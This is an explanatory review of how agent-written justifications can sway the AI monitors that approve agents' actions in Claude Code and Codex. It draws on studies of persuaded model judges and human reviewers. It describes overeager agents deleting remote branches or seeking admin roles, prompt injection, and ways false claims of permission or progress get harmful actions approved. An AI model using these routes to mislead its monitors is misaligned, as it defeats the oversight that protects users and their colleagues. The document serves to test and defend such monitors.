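# Testing whether persuasive explanations can sway the monitors that approve AI agents' actions

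## What action monitors do and why agents' explanations matter

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It takes a request in ordinary language and works through it in steps, such as reading a file or running a command, using the result of each step to choose the next. The agent acts through tool calls, which are commands or requests to do things such as run a shell command or send a file. Two well-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run software on a programmer's own machine.

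Some tool calls do irreversible harm, so the makers of AI agents had them ask the user before many of their actions. Users got into the habit of saying yes. They accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published five months later. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but a rate that high suggests that many people click without reading.

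An action monitor is a model that reads a proposed tool call and allows or blocks it. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a second model that makes this decision in place of the user. Anthropic calls it a classifier, and OpenAI calls it a reviewer.

A case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log shows the kind of decision a monitor makes. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". In git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work. Local branches sit on one person's machine, while remote branches sit on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern it had written. It was not acting maliciously, but the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Anthropic designed its monitor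 to block such a command.

A monitor can get a case like this wrong by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. The share of harmful actions it allows is its miss rate (technical papers usually say false-negative rate), and the share of harmless actions it blocks is its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate. A monitor could bring its miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or its false-alarm rate to zero by allowing everything, so neither rate means much without the other. A miss can also do more harm than a false alarm. In the branch case, a miss may destroy a colleague's work, while a false alarm typically leads to one retry, in which the agent finds another route or asks.

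Agents also tell the user what they are about to do and why, and some attach a reason to the request for approval. A justification is text offered in support of an action, whether true or false. Testing how justifications affect a monitor's verdicts is a job for a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find the faults before anyone else does. The team uses adversarial justifications, which are written for a test to win approval for an action that the monitor should block. How much they can influence the monitor depends on how it is built, and above all on what it reads.

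### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the permission setting in which Anthropic's monitor approves actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, new interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode by default. Many tool calls never reach the monitor, because Claude Code puts every action through a fixed order of checks and the first check that matches determines the outcome.

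Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow particular commands, forbid them or require a prompt. When it enters auto mode, it suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every command starting with "python", because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the monitor. Next, it approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with a few exceptions for sensitive locations. Nearly everything else goes to the monitor. Deleting remote branches requires a shell command, so it goes to the monitor unless a narrow rule already covers it.

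The monitor that Anthropic described in March 2026 works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that produces a single token (a word or piece of a word) without reasoning, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, a second stage reads the same input again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage corrects most of the filter's false alarms, but it also releases a few actions that the filter had rightly stopped. The full pipeline missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions.

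So a harmful call can get through either because the filter never flags it or because the reasoning stage overrides the flag. A tester who records only the final verdict will not know which happened.

Under its instructions, the monitor must judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor has to judge what the script does, and it must treat a chain of commands as one action. The instructions also count anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and they don't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an order.

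Under Anthropic's configuration guide, some rules block actions unconditionally. Others block by default, but a listed exception or the user's explicit intent can override them. Intent is explicit when the user's message describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. By the same logic, a user who wanted the remote branches deleted would have to say so and specify which ones. An approval covers only the one action it names, unless the user grants standing permission.

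The text that Anthropic removes before the monitor reads anything matters most for justifications. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls and the results that those calls return. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the monitor receives the user's messages, the tool calls other than simple lookups, and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. In the branch case, the monitor would read "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches the server returned or anything the agent wrote about them.

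During 2026 Anthropic began giving the monitor some facts again, this time supplied by software. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor now receives the current state of the repository. Before the agent sends code to a server, the monitor checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

Even with this design, the monitor still reads some of what the agent writes. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent, and the instruction it writes appears where the user's message would normally be. Within the subagent's session, the task therefore looks fully authorized. For this reason, Anthropic has the monitor check the task description at the moment of delegation, while it is still recognizable as the agent's choice. The monitor also reads the subagent's final report before the first agent does. A test of auto mode that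 assumed the monitor sees no agent-written text would miss these two places.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's agent Codex runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent by default has no network access and can typically change files only in the current workspace. It works without review inside the sandbox but has to ask for approval when it needs something outside.

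OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex can send approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer decides whether the action should run and returns a rationale. This changes only who answers the requests, and does not give Codex network access or more writable folders. Deleting remote branches requires contacting a server, so under the default settings the command would need approval and go to the reviewer.

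*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions. OpenAI optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer has a single, narrower job. The paper includes an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7, so for a monitor of this kind, the cases that matter are a handful among hundreds. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

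The reviewer reads much more than Anthropic's monitor does. It gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. The transcript leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill in missing information, though it rarely does.

The open-source code of Codex also has a field where the agent can attach a written justification to its request. Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a code change from March, kept that text in the structured description of the action that the reviewer receives and removed a second copy that had been reaching it by another path. ("Guardian" is the code's name for Auto-review.) At that point, at least, the information the reviewer used to make its decision included the agent's justification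 for its own action.

| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except simple lookups | The relevant ones |
| Results of tool calls | No, apart from selected facts that software supplies | The relevant ones |
| Reason attached to the action | No | Yes, in the code of March 2026 |

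These details go out of date quickly. The change log for 18 November 2026 in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists one change that reserves space in the reviewer's context for certain execution results and another that reuses the reviewer's history. Anyone who tests a monitor has to record its version and what that version could read.

OpenAI (2026) says that when it runs Codex internally, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them. After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer path or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn.

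OpenAI does not present this as a guarantee. The reviewer caught about 90% of synthetic overeager actions, and Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated red teams found cases where the reviewer "could be misled into approving commands without user approval".

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The branch deletion could come from any of them.

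The first is overeagerness. The agent understands the goal, a tidier repository, but goes further towards it than the user would approve. In another incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it sought a role with full administrative control. When an overeager agent explains its action, it tends to treat a broad goal as permission for a particular step.

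An honest mistake differs in that the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it might take a shared branch for one it created, or a live system for a test copy. Its explanation then includes a false statement in the same tone it would use for a true one.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The agent's explanation may then include claims that the attacker wrote. The last case is misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. This is the only case in which the agent itself would have a motive to deceive. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

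A misleading justification can accompany a dangerous action whatever the action's cause. Anthropic tuned its monitor for two causes, overeagerness and honest mistakes, and neither requires anyone to be trying to mislead. The problem is therefore more ordinary than the phrase "adversarial justification" suggests. It may also be harder, because an explanation given in good faith contains no sign of bad faith for a monitor to detect. Anthropic similarly calls overeager behavior tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find and the action looks like sensible problem-solving carried too far.

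How often each cause occurs depends on the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates. It also reported that GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work. The monitor should block the deletion regardless of whether the agent was careless, hijacked or scheming.

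### Facts and claims in the same sentence

If explanations could only mislead, the answer would be to delete them all. But some contain facts without which the monitor cannot decide well.

Suppose the agent writes that the user approved deleting the remote branches. If the user did so in an earlier message, the monitor can check that message and confirm the permission. If the user approved it somewhere the monitor cannot see, the agent's statement is true and may be the only evidence of permission. If the user never approved it, the monitor should give the statement no weight. The agent's wording can be identical in all three cases. The same is true of statements about the branches, such as who created them or whether anyone still needs them.

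Hiding the agent's text therefore also deprives the monitor of useful information. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, and the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback to protect the monitor from injected text. OpenAI's reviewer can look at the query result, but then it also reads whatever else the agent and its tools show it.

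Part of the difficulty goes away when the monitor doesn't have to take the agent's word for a fact, and both products have rules of this kind. Auto mode blocks a sweeping delete whose target is a variable that the monitor cannot resolve. Anthropic's documentation says that the block lifts if the agent runs the command again with the actual path written into it. The monitor then doesn't have to trust the agent about the target, because the command will delete only that path. If a user says to wait for review before deploying, only a later message from the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. In Codex, a user can approve one denied action for a single retry, and the software passes the reviewer a marker showing that approval, though the reviewer can still refuse.

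However, some relevant facts don't fit into a command or a marker, and real permission is hard to judge. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions that its monitor had let through, it found that in most of them the monitor had correctly recognized the danger but misjudged consent. The monitor had found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as a user's request to clean up some code changes, and had not checked whether that consent covered the action at hand. It made these errors even though the agent's own messages had been stripped out. A justification from the agent adds more text about consent, which the monitor was already misjudging.

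To pass a test of this, a monitor must still block the branch deletion when the agent falsely claims permission, and must allow the same deletion when the user has named those branches and asked for them to be deleted. The test needs both cases, because a monitor that ignores every explanation, even true ones, would get a perfect score if all the justifications were false.

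## How explanations change model judges' verdicts

A model judge is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as an answer to a question or the record of an agent's session, and decides whether it is correct. Developers use judges to score and train other models. Like an action monitor, a judge has to accept or reject something based on the available evidence, often with an explanation attached. Most of the controlled evidence on how such explanations affect decisions comes from studies of judges.

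In the main experiments, researchers keep the judged object fixed, change only the text that comes with it, and ask for a verdict on each version. A judge that relied on the object alone would give the same verdict every time.

### Plausible explanations raise acceptance

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs this experiment on questions about images, using a test set called JUPE. The judge is given a picture, such as a medical image or a chart, with a question about it and a candidate answer. It has no answer key, so it must check the answer against the picture before picking one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set has 180 questions, 96 with a wrong candidate answer and 84 with a right one.

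Fourteen judges from five model families saw each answer alone and with several kinds of text, nearly all written by GPT-5.4 mini. A plain justification is a short explanation, written after the answer, of why it is correct. A reasoning trace is the working that the model produced along with the answer. The model also rewrote the trace to be deliberately persuasive, using one of 41 techniques. The two controls were a generic paragraph that would fit any picture and a reasoning trace from a different question.

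| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic paragraph | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw plain justifications (by 12.7 percentage points), reasoning traces (13.8) or deliberately persuasive explanations (12.5). Deliberate persuasion therefore worked no better than plain justification. With any of the three, an average judge accepted about twelve more of the 96 wrong answers.

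The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. When given a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" without one, and called 23% "definitely correct". Some of these reversals are noise, since a few of the models give varying output. With the generic paragraph instead, the judges accepted only 10% of the same answers, which gives a rough idea of the amount of noise.

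Judges also rejected right answers less often, by about 11 points, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled and overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%. Anyone tracking only accuracy would have concluded that the explanations were harmless. Using a signal-detection analysis, Cai and colleagues attributed the change mainly to the judges' decision criterion (how much evidence against an answer they need before they reject it). They found no clear average change in how well the judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

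The judges may simply have been bad at the task to begin with. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers, while a coin toss would reject 50%. When Cai and colleagues had the judges answer the main questions themselves, they got 52.1% right on average. Perhaps they deferred to the explanation because they didn't know the answers, which would be fairly sensible.

Persuasive explanations still swayed the judges when they knew the answer, but the effect was about half as large. On a second set of 70 easy questions, each with a deliberately wrong candidate answer, the judges' own answers were right 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong candidates without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one, with drops for 11 of the 14 judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points when it saw persuasive explanations.

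### What the text has to contain

Explanations raised acceptance when they supported the specific answer to the specific question. In the controls, a generic paragraph slightly lowered acceptance, so adding prose was not enough to persuade the judges. A trace from another question lowered acceptance a great deal for every judge, which means the judges could at least detect that the explanation didn't fit.

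That inference isn't certain, because neither control removes only the specific support. Human raters also thought the generic paragraph read worse than the real explanations, and the borrowed trace usually supported a different answer. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless specific support played a large part.

The same idea largely explains why the amount of rhetoric didn't matter. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each text contained, from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had zero correlation with the drop in rejection. The technique rated most rhetorical lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and the one rated least rhetorical lowered it by 14.4. All the persuasive texts were rewrites of the same reasoning traces, under instructions to keep the evidence and invent no visual details, so every version kept the specific support and added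 rhetoric to it.

No technique averaged as much as 3 on the five-point scale, so the experiment shows only that moderate rhetoric adds nothing to an explanation that already makes a specific case. It doesn't show what heavy rhetoric would do, or what rhetoric would do without such a case.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing rhetoric by itself. They took maths problems from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and asked 14 judges to score them from 0 to 5. Then they added one of seven rhetorical appeals to each solution, including flattery, pity, an expert's approval and majority agreement. The appeals contained no mathematics, so a fair grader would ignore them.

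Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested was vulnerable. Scores did rise in many cases, but the changes were small. The appeal with the largest effect raised scores by an average of 3.55%, or a little over a tenth of a point on a typical starting score of 3.5, and that average excludes the cases where the score didn't rise. GPT-4o, if anything, became harsher. Its score for the wrong solutions rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark and fell in the other 28, and telling it that most people agreed with a solution lowered the score on all six benchmarks. The test also included no correct solutions, so it cannot show whether a grader became more generous to all solutions or got worse at spotting errors.

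False statements of fact changed verdicts much more. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 recorded sessions in which an agent attempted tasks on websites, such as shopping or booking a room. Each record contains screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning at every step. A model rewrote only the reasoning, and nine judges then decided whether the agent had completed its task.

In one session, the user wanted a hotel package from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the error and marked the task as failed. In a version with rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the site had confirmed the date. The click and the screenshots were unchanged, but the judge marked the task as a success.

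Some of the rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others added false content, such as progress that had never happened or website faults that had never occurred. More confident wording raised the share of failed sessions that judges passed as successes by 5 to 10 points. Invented progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. (The paper calls this share the false-positive rate. For an action monitor, the matching figure is the miss rate.)

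Both studies tested GPT-4o as a judge. Rhetorical appeals mostly lowered the scores it gave to incorrect maths, while made-up claims of progress nearly doubled the share of failed web sessions it passed. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the JUPE result that the substance of an explanation matters more than its tone.

Judges' difficulty reading images explains at most part of why explanations sway them. When the *Gaming the Judge* researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's wrong passes by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. Judges also use the images. When Cai and colleagues blanked them out, judges nearly always got worse at telling right answers from wrong, both with and without explanations.

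Judges seem to check whether the explanation and the conclusion agree with each other, and treat that as a substitute for checking either against the evidence. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited judges of maths solutions. When the auditors changed only the final number of a solution, so that it no longer followed from the working, a judge called V4-Flash accepted 18% of the altered solutions and Qwen3.6 accepted 34%. When they also carried the wrong number through the working, which added errors but made the solution more coherent, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%. Errors in the working that left the final answer correct made almost no difference to any judge's verdicts.

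Fluency also seems to matter mainly when it is missing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that inserting stray factual statements into a chain of reasoning, which breaks its flow, made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer. Polishing an already fluent text may gain little.

Judges can also rely on material that makes no argument. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to check whether documents were current, given both the texts and a record about them. They relied on the record and missed faults they could have found in the texts. Rewording the gap in the record didn't help, so they probably weren't misled by an explicit false claim. The experiment was small, with 24 pairs of items and four judges, but action monitors face a similar situation because they often see a convenient summary alongside the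 raw evidence.

Even a visual pointer can make a model judge accept more wrong answers. In a further test of 120 questions about objects in photographs, plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object that the answer named lowered it further, to 50.3%. The box only showed the judge where to look, which was the wrong object when the answer was wrong, and added no claim about whether the answer was right.

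### Which judges resist

Explanations affected some judges much more than others. For the eight open models in JUPE, whose weights anyone can download, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 percentage points when the answers came with an explanation. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers with explanations than without.

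These two resisted for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to text of any kind. It was about as ready to accept an answer with a good explanation as with the generic paragraph, and the trace from another question swayed it less than it swayed any other judge. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected only 28.1% of wrong answers when it saw them alone, but it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came with any explanation-like text, even text without substance. It is unclear why, though the extra text may have prompted it to check the answers more carefully.

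Luna's resistance did not carry over to the separate set of questions about objects in photographs, where explanations made it accept more wrong answers, as they did with other judges. A good result on one set of items is therefore weak evidence that a judge is robust.

How much explanations sway a given judge seems to be a fairly stable trait. When Cai and colleagues replaced the plain justifications with ones written by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, the average drop was almost the same (12.4 points), and the judges most affected before tended to be the most affected again, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the main set and the photograph set was 0.77.

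The techniques that sway a judge are much less stable. In JUPE, there was little agreement between judges on which of the 41 techniques worked best, and the ranking for the same judge changed a good deal depending on whether the writer had seen the image. In the maths study, the appeal to majority agreement that backfired on GPT-4o raised the scores that a Qwen model gave on five of six benchmarks. A ranking of techniques from one judge is therefore of little use for predicting which ones will sway another.

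Ordinary accuracy doesn't identify the resistant judges either. Most of the judges in *Gaming the Judge* had similar F1 scores, which combine the share of real successes a judge finds with the share of its reported successes that are real. But their errors differed widely when they read rewritten reasoning. In JUPE, Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly but still became more lenient.

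Model size is also a poor guide to which judges resist persuasion, though the evidence is more mixed than some of these papers suggest. In JUPE, larger Qwen3-VL models lost less when shown plain justifications. The 2-billion-parameter model lost about 40 points, the 8-billion one 23 and the 32-billion one 18. In the Gemma family, however, the middle-sized model lost the most. Hwang and colleagues found that size gave no consistent protection, and one of the persuasion studies below found that a small model resisted better than a much larger one from the same family.

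### When both sides argue

An action monitor often receives information from more than one source, and the user's instructions may conflict with the agent's explanation. Legal judges also face such conflicts, though judges of images and web sessions never do.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases, each time with one argument from each side.

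Because these cases have no agreed right answer, Suttle and Lillis couldn't count errors. They measured how much the result depended on who was arguing. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if the arguments made no difference, each of two advocates should win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that won m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

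which is the distance from an even split. It is 0 if the two win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the better advocate won between 58% and 70% of cases. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, its share went from 63% to just over 90%.

Some of this influence is appropriate, because a court should respond to better arguments, and the arguments' legal content did play some role. When an advocate that had read the arguments from the real case faced a copy of itself that hadn't, the informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the quality of the arguments is hard to judge, and two law graduates who compared 180 pairs agreed on only 100 of them. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The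 model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the judges were evidently responding to something the graduates didn't value.

For anyone testing a monitor, the most useful finding is that one judge seemed immune to good advocates because it couldn't tell the arguments apart. That judge, GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest persuadability of all. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which it read the two sides, its decision changed in 58% of cases. When they gave it a one-sided argument against its own earlier view, it switched 82% of the time.

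In the same follow-up trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in only 11% of cases when the order changed, and in 7–11% when it read an argument for the other side. It was also one of the two models that resisted persuasion in JUPE, which is some reason to think its steadiness is real and not specific to one task.

Suttle and Lillis ran the one-sided trials in two ways. The judge either saw only the facts and the opposing argument, or saw them after its own earlier decision in a conversation. Some models defended their earlier decision when they could see it, but the Claude models switched more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% of trials without its earlier decision in view and in 55% with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way to the person it is talking to. This matters for monitors that rule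 on a second request with their first ruling still in the context, and a recent change to Codex reuses the reviewer's history. We can't infer how that reviewer behaves from Claude's behavior in legal cases, but a test of it would need to include the history.

### When the persuasion continues

An agent whose action is refused can try another explanation. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied repeated persuasion in six models, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. After a model gave its initial answer, it received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers asked the question again after each message to record the model's answer directly, since a model may protest against an argument and then adopt its conclusion. They left these checks out of the conversation.

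Some models changed their answers quickly. For Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest, 82.5% of the changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini resisted the longest, and across the three subjects it kept its right answer in about 72% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B. A test with a single message would therefore have caught most of the Llama model's changes but missed a substantial share of GPT-4o-mini's.

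Model size did not predict resistance here either. Qwen 2.5-7B resisted persuasion in 49% of cases and the 72-billion-parameter version in 33%. Resistance also varied a lot by subject. All but one of the models were least resistant on medical questions, where GPT-4o-mini's rate was 43%, compared with 84% on general knowledge. The techniques' effects again varied by model. On general knowledge, presenting the persuader as an authority made Llama 3.3-70B less resistant and Mistral 7B considerably more resistant.

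Huang and colleagues tested six models, none of them frontier models and most well behind those available today, so the percentages are unlikely to hold for a current monitor. It is probably still worth testing more than one attempt, because a monitor's first answer doesn't necessarily predict its fourth.

### From judging answers to approving actions

Explanations can also sway monitors. *Evaluating AI Agent Persuasion of Safety Monitors* (2025) found that, for the most persuasive model, approval of prohibited actions rose from 7% to 43% when the monitor read the model's justification.

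How far the detailed results on judges apply to monitors depends on what the monitor reads. The web-agent study closely matches Claude Code's check on a subagent's final report, which can describe progress that never happened, as the rewritten reasoning did. Approving a single command is different because the decision comes before the action, so there is no outcome to compare with the explanation. The disputed facts also concern permission and the current state of things, such as who created a branch.

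*Gaming the Judge* tested agents on websites partly because an agent there can't tamper with what the judge sees, and it warns that its findings may not fully extend to agents that run code or change files. An agent with access to files could create the document that its explanation cites. Checking the explanation against the evidence would then protect less, because the agent may have written some of the evidence.

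The judges' settings also matter. Cai and colleagues ran theirs with as little reasoning as each provider allowed, whereas the second stage of Claude Code's monitor is instructed to reason carefully. Reasoning may not help much, since judges in a separate trial that had to reason before their verdict still rated wrong answers higher when explanations came with them. Format made more of a difference, with explanations raising the rating of wrong answers by 20–23% of the scale when the answer and explanation were merged into one response, compared with about 14% when they were separate. A tester might therefore underestimate the effect by putting a justification in its own field when the real monitor reads it as part of a running transcript.

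Different base rates are another reason not to apply these percentages to monitors. More than half of the main JUPE answers are wrong, while OpenAI's reviewer denies very few requests. A monitor may also have instructions to block when in doubt, while the judges in JUPE's main trials had no such instructions. Either difference could change how readily a model accepts an answer or action before it reads any explanation.

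The biggest difference is probably that the judges in these experiments had evidence that could settle the question. In JUPE the picture contains the answer, and in the web study the judge could check the screenshots and clicks, so a judge that accepted an explanation contradicting this evidence was clearly wrong. A monitor deciding on the branch deletion may have no such evidence about the user's permission. We can't use experiments on images and websites to determine how often it should accept an explanation it can't check.

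## How explanations change human reviewers' decisions

Testing a monitor also depends on people, who must label which actions it should block before anyone can calculate a miss rate. People also take over when a monitor keeps blocking actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Without a monitor, the user approves each command, so the fair comparison for a monitor that explanations can sway is a person who reads the same explanations.

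Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI recommends an answer, with or without reasons, and a person makes the final decision. A user who reads an agent's request and its explanation is in much the same position.

### Recommendations with and without reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that holds competitions for ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 real entries to a health equity competition met the minimum standard for the next round. In one condition they worked alone, in another they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and in a third they also saw a written rationale for the recommendation.

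When GPT-4 advised failing an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Rationales had no clear effect when GPT-4 advised failing an entry on a factual criterion or advised passing it.

This experiment has mixed implications for action monitors. Whether "clean up old branches" authorizes deleting a colleague's branch is closer to a subjective criterion than a factual one, so approvals may be the kind of decision that rationales influence most. But when an agent justifies an action, it is always arguing for approval, and in this experiment rationales for passing an entry had no more effect than the recommendation alone.

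*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those without any, but that those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version as finding that bare recommendations improved the quality of decisions and that rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales were more likely to reject entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The versions agree that rationales increased compliance and did not improve quality over recommendations alone, but they disagree on whether people with rationales did better than people working alone.

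Lane and colleagues attribute the extra compliance to how persuasive the rationales were and how coherent they were across criteria. Model judges made a similar error when they accepted wrong maths answers more readily because the working matched those answers.

Some evidence points the other way. Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. The rationale may have given them something to check, but evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more.

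### When the AI is wrong

A test with adversarial justifications is about cases where the advice is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide what happens in them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) reported results separately for right and wrong advice. In the study, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person received AI predictions for the images, ten right and two wrong. Some people saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, while others also read an explanation written by a language model.

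| Change in accuracy with AI help, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more in both cases. It helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, it gained people 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost them 6.5 when it was wrong. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and these effects stay the same size whatever a is, the net benefit of the explanation is

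4.8a − 6.5(1 − a)

which is positive only when a is above about 0.58. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so a reviewer who leans on its explanations could have a good record overall and still do worse on the few requests that matter.

The misleading explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case the AI mistook an abnormal but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but this benign mole was asymmetric too. Someone without medical training could see the asymmetry in the picture and feel they had checked the diagnosis. Likewise, an agent could justify deleting a branch with true facts, such as its age and lack of recent changes, that don't establish that the agent has permission to delete it.

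Doctors handled the AI's advice better. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph, and report that the physicians benefited from the AI's help while resisting its errors. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), they gained 25.8 points when the AI gave only a prediction and 17.7 when it added a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the physicians directly with the other group, whose task was very different.

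In the MIT Solve experiment, rationales influenced the 72 experts about as much as the 156 other screeners. But "expert" there meant someone affiliated with the organization, such as an employee, a sponsor or a reviewer, and even a real specialist can't look up the answer to a subjective question. Expertise probably helps most when it lets the reviewer check the explanation.

Strong rhetoric seems to add as little to an explanation's effect on people as it did with model judges. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with a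 neutral explanation than with none. The extreme style had no further effect, except that people took longer to decide.

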